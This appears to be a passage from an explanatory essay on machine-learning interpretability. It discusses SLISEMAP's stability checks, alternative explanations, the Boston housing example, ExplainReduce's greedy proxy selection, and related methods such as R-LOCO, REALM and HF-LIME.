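The four researchers were aware that a map might show only noise, and *Using Slisemap to interpret physical data* introduces three checks for it.

Permutation loss tests whether SLISEMAP has found any connection between features and targets. The researchers shuffle the targets among the items, make a new map, and divide the loss on the real data by the loss on the shuffled data. A value near one would mean that the real targets were no easier to fit than shuffled ones. The value stayed below one on all three datasets, which rules out pure noise. Part of a map could still reflect noise, as may be the case with GeckoQ, because a value below one requires only some connection between features and targets.

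Local model stability tests whether different samples of the data lead to the same set of local models. The researchers make two maps from samples of equal size and pair each local model on one with a local model on the other, choosing the pairs that make the total distance between coefficients as small as possible. The score is

stability = 1 − (total distance of the best pairing) / (average total distance of a random pairing)

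The score is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets that match no better than random pairs. In an invented example, two noisy samples from the same function scored about 0.87. On the real datasets, the score soon rose above that for shuffled targets as the sample size increased, especially on the jet data.

Neighbourhood stability measures how consistently individual items keep the same neighbours when the sample changes. The researchers make two maps from samples that share half their items. For each shared item, they list the shared items within a distance of one on each map, then divide the number on both lists by the number on either. If each list has ten items and five of them are the same, the score is 5/15, or 0.33. The average score over all shared items was reasonable for the jets but lower for both sets of molecules.

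The sets of local models were stable on all three datasets, but a new sample could give a molecule quite different neighbours. The researchers attribute this mainly to alternative explanations and advise caution in interpreting a single molecule's position. A chemist can be more confident that a certain kind of local model exists in the data than that a particular molecule belongs to it.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

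None of these checks compares an explanation with what the black box model does. The researchers also validated the maps with domain knowledge. The agreement with chemistry and physics is reassuring, but it shows that the explanations are plausible, not that they are faithful to the model. For example, a biologist would have approved of an explanation that the wolf classifier relied on the animals' snouts, even though the classifier in fact relied on snow.

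Fidelity loss is more direct evidence, and it was close to zero on the jets. But it was almost as low for local models fitted to the PCA and t-SNE maps, so it is not a reason to prefer SLISEMAP there. The main physical findings also had the same direction in every cluster, so a single logistic regression might have shown that wide jets tend to come from gluons. The new information is in the differences between clusters, which theory had not predicted.

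A stronger test would plant a known flaw in a black box model, as Ribeiro and colleagues did with the snow, and see whether the map exposes it. The synthetic benchmark comes closest to this. SLISEMAP recovered three rules that the researchers had planted in the data, but they used no black box model.

The tests on scientific data were also limited to three datasets with fewer than 40 features, each meaningful to a specialist. The researchers chose such datasets because a linear model with hundreds of coefficients, or with coefficients for obscure quantities, would not explain much. More features would also require more data, since SLISEMAP fits its local models only to real items. Even in these datasets, molecules in sparse parts of the map had few neighbours to support their local models. The researchers warn that those models may overfit and can differ greatly from the cluster averages.

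## Whether many local explanations explain the whole model

SLISEMAP gives every item its own local model. Björklund and colleagues claim that the embedding and these local models together form a global explanation of the black box model.

SLISEMAP's local explanations don't explain the whole model by a strict definition. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) defines a global explanation as a model of low complexity that approximates the black box model well over the whole region of inputs relevant to the task. SLISEMAP's local models are accurate on the items in the dataset, but they are too complex to meet this definition, with 14,000 numbers for 1,000 items with 11 features. The map also can't be used to predict the output for a new input, because SLISEMAP needs an item's target to place it.

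The claim may still hold in a looser sense, depending on what the reader wants from a global explanation. At a minimum, the reader might want an overview of the different ways the black box model treats its inputs. For this, the map must include every important kind of local model, and a new sample of the data must produce the same kinds. The stability tests on molecules and jets support the claim in this sense.

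A compact description of the whole model consists of a few readable local models and a note of which items each one covers. It has to stay accurate when those few models replace all the others. SLISEMAP doesn't produce such a description itself. Analysts make one afterwards by clustering the local models' coefficients and reading the average coefficients of each cluster.

A substitute for the black box model has to match its predictions for items that are not on the map. This requires a rule for choosing a local model from the inputs alone, and finding that rule can be the hard part. In the toy dataset, the three local models return the first, second and third inputs, respectively, but none of them determines which of the three is largest, which is the main thing the black box model computes.

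### Items with several explanations

A toy item has the inputs 1.2, 1.2, −0.3 and 0.5. The black box model returns 1.2, and so do two of the local models, x₁ and x₂, so the item fits equally well into two clusters. If its first input rises to 1.3, the output rises too, as x₁ predicts. If the first input falls to 1.1, the output stays at 1.2, as x₂ predicts. Both explanations are partly right because the black box model changes its behaviour at this point.

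Other alternative explanations fit only by coincidence. Two linear models with different coefficients agree wherever their predictions cross, so an item near such a crossing can fit a local model from a distant cluster almost perfectly, even though the black box model follows a different rule there. Fidelity loss can't distinguish this from a true tie, because it checks only one prediction per item. Someone who can query the black box model could change the inputs slightly and see which local model still matches its predictions. This check is impossible with only observed labels.

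Björklund and colleagues looked for alternative explanations in the Boston housing dataset, which describes 506 areas of the city and its suburbs in 1970. They drew the same map seven times, each time colouring every point by how well its local model fitted a different selected item. Some items were fitted well only by the local models in one neighbourhood of the map, but others were fitted well by models in several neighbourhoods. Moving an item between neighbourhoods that both fit it barely changes the loss, so many different maps are almost equally good. Seven items are too few to show how common such items are.

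*Using Slisemap to interpret physical data* replies that all local explanation methods have alternative explanations, and that SLISEMAP, unlike most others, makes them apparent. Alternatives are inherent to methods that fit an approximation around an item, such as LIME and SLISE, but not to SHAP, since exact Shapley values are unique. They would give the two tied inputs of the toy item equal shares. However, SHAP gets this single answer by averaging over cases, without determining which rule applies.

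The ambiguity is also harder to see than the reply suggests, because an ordinary SLISEMAP plot shows each item once, in one place, whether or not the item is ambiguous. To see the ambiguity, the user has to colour the map by each local model's error on a chosen item, as in the Boston example, or compare several maps. The colouring is easy because SLISEMAP has already computed these errors for every item.

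Alternative explanations are more of a problem for explaining one item than for the overview, as the stability tests suggested. Seppäläinen and colleagues suggest collecting all the local models that fit an item and using them to estimate how uncertain the item's explanation is. For the tied toy item, the coefficient of the first input would then be between 0 and 1.

### What a negative coefficient means in Boston

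The Boston map also led to the most practical advice in the SLISEMAP paper. In the journal version, the number of rooms has a positive coefficient in most clusters of local models but a negative one in a cluster of industrial areas with high property taxes. The paper concludes that these conditions make large homes less desirable and suggests that this could help with city planning and construction decisions.

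The targets appear to be the observed home values, since the paper separately labels the runs that use a black box model. If so, the coefficient describes the data. Among the areas weighted most heavily in those local models, those with more rooms per home tended to have lower home values, with the other features held equal. If the targets had been predictions, the coefficient would have described the black box model and might have exposed a strange rule in it.

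Neither would show what happens to home values when a city builds larger homes, because the areas in the dataset already differ in many ways. For example, the large homes in industrial areas might be in worse repair, and the dataset doesn't record the condition of homes. The areas in the cluster have high taxes and heavy industry, but that doesn't establish why the coefficient is negative.

SLISEMAP introduces a further problem because it uses the home values to group the areas. In four invented areas, an extra room adds $2,000 to the typical home value, and unrelated causes add or subtract $3,000.

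| Area | Rooms per home | Home value ($1,000s) |
|---|---|---|
| P | 5 | 20 |
| Q | 5 | 26 |
| R | 7 | 24 |
| S | 7 | 30 |

Pairing P with R and Q with S explains these values perfectly, with two lines that both rise by $2,000 per room. Pairing P with S and Q with R also explains them perfectly, but the line for P and S rises by $5,000 per room and the line for Q and R falls by $1,000. Each line misses the other pair by the same amount in both arrangements, so only the small penalty on coefficients favours the first. A negative coefficient can therefore result from the grouping alone.

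It is unclear whether this happened in Boston. One check would be to group the areas by industry and tax alone, leaving out home values, and see whether the coefficient is still negative. The preprint is another reason for caution, because in it Björklund and colleagues singled out a different coefficient on the same dataset. Industry had a weak positive coefficient in most clusters and a strongly negative one in a cluster with a lot of industry. They concluded that some industrial zoning might be good but too much is harmful. Both patterns may be real, but a city planner would have drawn different conclusions from each version.

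### Reducing hundreds of local models to a few

If many local models fit the same items, most of them are redundant, and a few might replace the rest. ExplainReduce, which Seppäläinen and colleagues published in 2025, is based on this idea. It takes local explanations from any method that can also make predictions, such as LIME, SHAP or SLISEMAP, computes the error of each on every item, and selects k explanations as a proxy set.

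The user can choose between three goals. The first is high coverage, the share of items that at least one proxy in the set predicts within a given tolerance. The second is a low average loss when each item uses its best proxy. The third, called "balanced", is a high weighted sum of coverage and the relative reduction in loss, with equal weights by default.

Finding the best set takes a lot of computation, since there are about 255 billion ways to choose five explanations from 500. ExplainReduce therefore uses a greedy algorithm. It picks the local model that improves the goal most, then the one that adds most to the first, and so on until it has k. To illustrate, the table gives the squared error of three candidate models on each of the five days from the energy example.

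| Local model | A | B | C | D | E | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 − t | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 400 | 100 |
| t − 18 | 400 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Always 6 | 16 | 1 | 36 | 1 | 16 | 14 |

Suppose the goal is to cover the days with two proxies. If errors have to be under 2 kWh, the algorithm first picks a sloping line that covers three days, then the other sloping line, which covers the remaining two. If errors only have to be under 5 kWh, it first picks the flat line, which covers four days, then adds either sloping line to cover day C. Both pairs cover every day, but in the second pair, two of the days are covered only by the flat line, as if temperature had no effect on them.

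Minimising the loss has the same problem here. The greedy algorithm picks the flat line first because it has the lowest average error, then adds a sloping line, which brings the loss down to 3.4. The two sloping lines together would have brought it to zero, but the algorithm never removes a line it has already picked.

There is a limit to how badly it can do. At every step, some member of the best possible set would close at least 1/k of the gap between the current coverage and the best coverage. The algorithm picks a model that is at least as good, so each step leaves at most 1 − 1/k of the gap. After k steps, coverage is at least

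1 − (1 − 1/k)^k

times the best possible. This is 75 per cent for two proxies and 67 per cent for five, and it never falls below 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent. For loss, the guarantee applies to the improvement over a starting value, not to the final loss, so it doesn't rule out ending at 3.4 when zero was possible.

In practice the greedy algorithm did better than its guarantee. Seppäläinen and colleagues compared its choices with the best possible sets of five from 100 LIME explanations on four datasets. Its coverage averaged 97 to 99 per cent of the best possible. Its loss on the training items was 1.25 to 2.1 times the lowest possible, but the difference largely disappeared on unseen items.

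Tests of the whole procedure covered twelve datasets and black box models including neural networks, random forests and support vector machines. About five proxies often matched the full set of 500 explanations on unseen items, and sometimes had a lower loss. This is possible because a model fitted around one item can fit that item's peculiarities, while the selection favours models that work for many items. The loss usually fell quickly up to about five proxies and then levelled off. Proxies chosen at random did worse.

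For the jet classifier, four proxies were enough to show the patterns described earlier. One of them, with large positive coefficients for two measures of a jet's width, covered both the most quark-like and the most gluon-like jets. This is good evidence that the classifier can be described compactly, because the local models are few and readable, and the researchers measured how well such small sets replace the rest.

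### Choosing a model for an unseen item

A proxy set still does not determine which proxy to use for a new item. During training, ExplainReduce assigns each item to the proxy with the lowest error, which requires knowing the target. For an unseen item, it uses the proxy of the nearest training item, measured by straight-line distance between their features. Seppäläinen and colleagues acknowledge that this has obvious limitations and advise users to choose a distance that suits their data.

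The Adult dataset contains census data on 48,842 people, and the black box model is a neural network that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. On unseen people, a single global linear model had a lower loss than even the full sets of local models. However, the global model covered only about 60 per cent of items, fewer than the local models did, and had a higher loss on the training items.

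These results are compatible because coverage measures whether a suitable local model exists, while the loss on unseen items also depends on finding it. The local sets probably contained a good model for most people, but choosing by nearest neighbour often selected a different one. Distance is a crude basis for this choice when it combines features as different as age and occupation. The global model avoids this problem because it applies to everyone.

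A low loss on unseen items doesn't prove the choice was right, either. Suppose a new toy item has inputs 1.0, 0.9, 0 and 0, and its nearest neighbour belongs to the cluster for the second input. The prediction is 0.9 instead of 1.0, which may be good enough for a substitute. But the explanation attributes the prediction to the second input, when the black box model used the first.

The synthetic test of ExplainReduce was easier in this respect. Seppäläinen and colleagues generated four clusters of items, each with its own linear rule, and the proxies recovered the rules and matched most items to the right one. The clusters had different centres in the input space, so an item's neighbours usually followed the same rule. In other data, items with similar inputs may follow different rules.

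Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, independently support grouping items by how a model treats them rather than by their inputs. Their method, R-LOCO, measures how much worse the prediction for each item becomes when each feature is left out in turn. It then clusters the items by these losses and reports the average importance of each feature in the cluster. One test function adds the first two features when the sixth is negative or zero, and the third and fourth when it is positive. R-LOCO identified the features in use 97 per cent of the time, compared with 89 per cent when it clustered items by their inputs, 53 per cent for LIME and 41 per cent for Shapley values.

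Shapley values score low partly because they are defined by comparing an item with typical ones, including those with the opposite sign of the sixth feature, so they give some credit to features that the model doesn't use for this item. The basic version of R-LOCO can't separate effects that differ only in sign. If a model returns the second feature when the first is positive and the negative of the second when the first is negative, the importances are identical in both cases, whereas two linear models with slopes of 1 and −1 would separate them. R-LOCO also has to assign new items by their distance from the clusters.

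*GRANITE* (2026) avoids that step by dividing the feature space itself into regions, for example with a decision tree, so a new item's features determine its region. The division is meant to reduce disagreement between explanation methods.

The researchers who mapped the molecules and jets suggested that a more interpretable procedure might replace the black box models. Cheng, Na and Li (2026), in *REALM*, come close to this for neural networks. Many networks consist of units that either pass on a positive signal or output zero. For any given combination of active units, the network reduces to a linear formula. A deep network has too many combinations to list, so Cheng and colleagues first train a simpler network with one hidden layer to imitate it. They cluster that network's combinations into groups and fit a linear model in each. They then train a logistic regression to predict an item's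 group from its features.

In one variant, this logistic regression also makes the assignments, so a person can read both how a model is chosen and the model itself. This variant performed about as well as the main version. The same design could express the toy black box model exactly, by giving each of the first three inputs a score equal to its value and choosing the model with the highest score.

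REALM predicted better than the other readable models on all three of its tabular datasets, but less accurately than ordinary neural networks and the tree-based method XGBoost. On California house prices, it used 150 linear models, which is too many for a compact description, and the logistic regression reproduced the assignments less well.

More groups can also make assignments less stable. In an idealised setting, Cheng and colleagues show that their guarantee against random changes in the input applies only if the highest group score exceeds the second-highest by a margin proportional to √(2 log(K − 1)), where K is the number of groups. Going from five groups to 150 nearly doubles this margin if everything else stays the same.

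### Curved models and the space between items

The number of groups also depends on the kind of local model. Suppose a black box model returns the square of its only input. Linear local models would have slopes ranging from strongly negative to strongly positive, and an analyst who sorted them into five clusters might report five behaviours, although a single quadratic model would describe them all. With linear local models, the clusters on a SLISEMAP map therefore show how many straight pieces it takes to approximate the black box model, which may be more than the number of rules in it.

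*Beyond Linear Surrogates* (Shrestha, Dubey and Liu, 2025) measured how much accuracy a local explanation loses by being linear. Its method, HF-LIME, samples artificial items close to the one it explains and fits a model made of connected linear pieces, which can bend. On five datasets, HF-LIME's error was on average 64.8 per cent lower than LIME's. It was 32 per cent lower than that of LEMON, which samples in the same way as HF-LIME but fits a straight line, so much of LIME's error came from its sampling and a good part from its linear form. The drawback is that a bent model no longer has one slope per feature. SLISEMAP can in principle use other kinds of local model too, but the published maps use linear and logistic regression.

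Better local models would still not show what the black box model does between the items. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if it narrows down which function the model could be computing. They prove that many popular explanations are uninformative when the range of possible functions is too complex. For example, gradients are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, as is SHAP if the model could be any decision tree.

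A map has a similar limit. Two black box models can agree on every real item and still differ elsewhere, as in the earlier SLISE example, so the local models describe the space between items only if the black box model changes gradually. Seppäläinen and colleagues state this assumption when they say that similar items will often have similar explanations if the black box model is smooth in that region. Their results on unseen items suggest that the assumption is often good enough for new items drawn from the same data, but those results are not evidence about inputs unlike any in the dataset.
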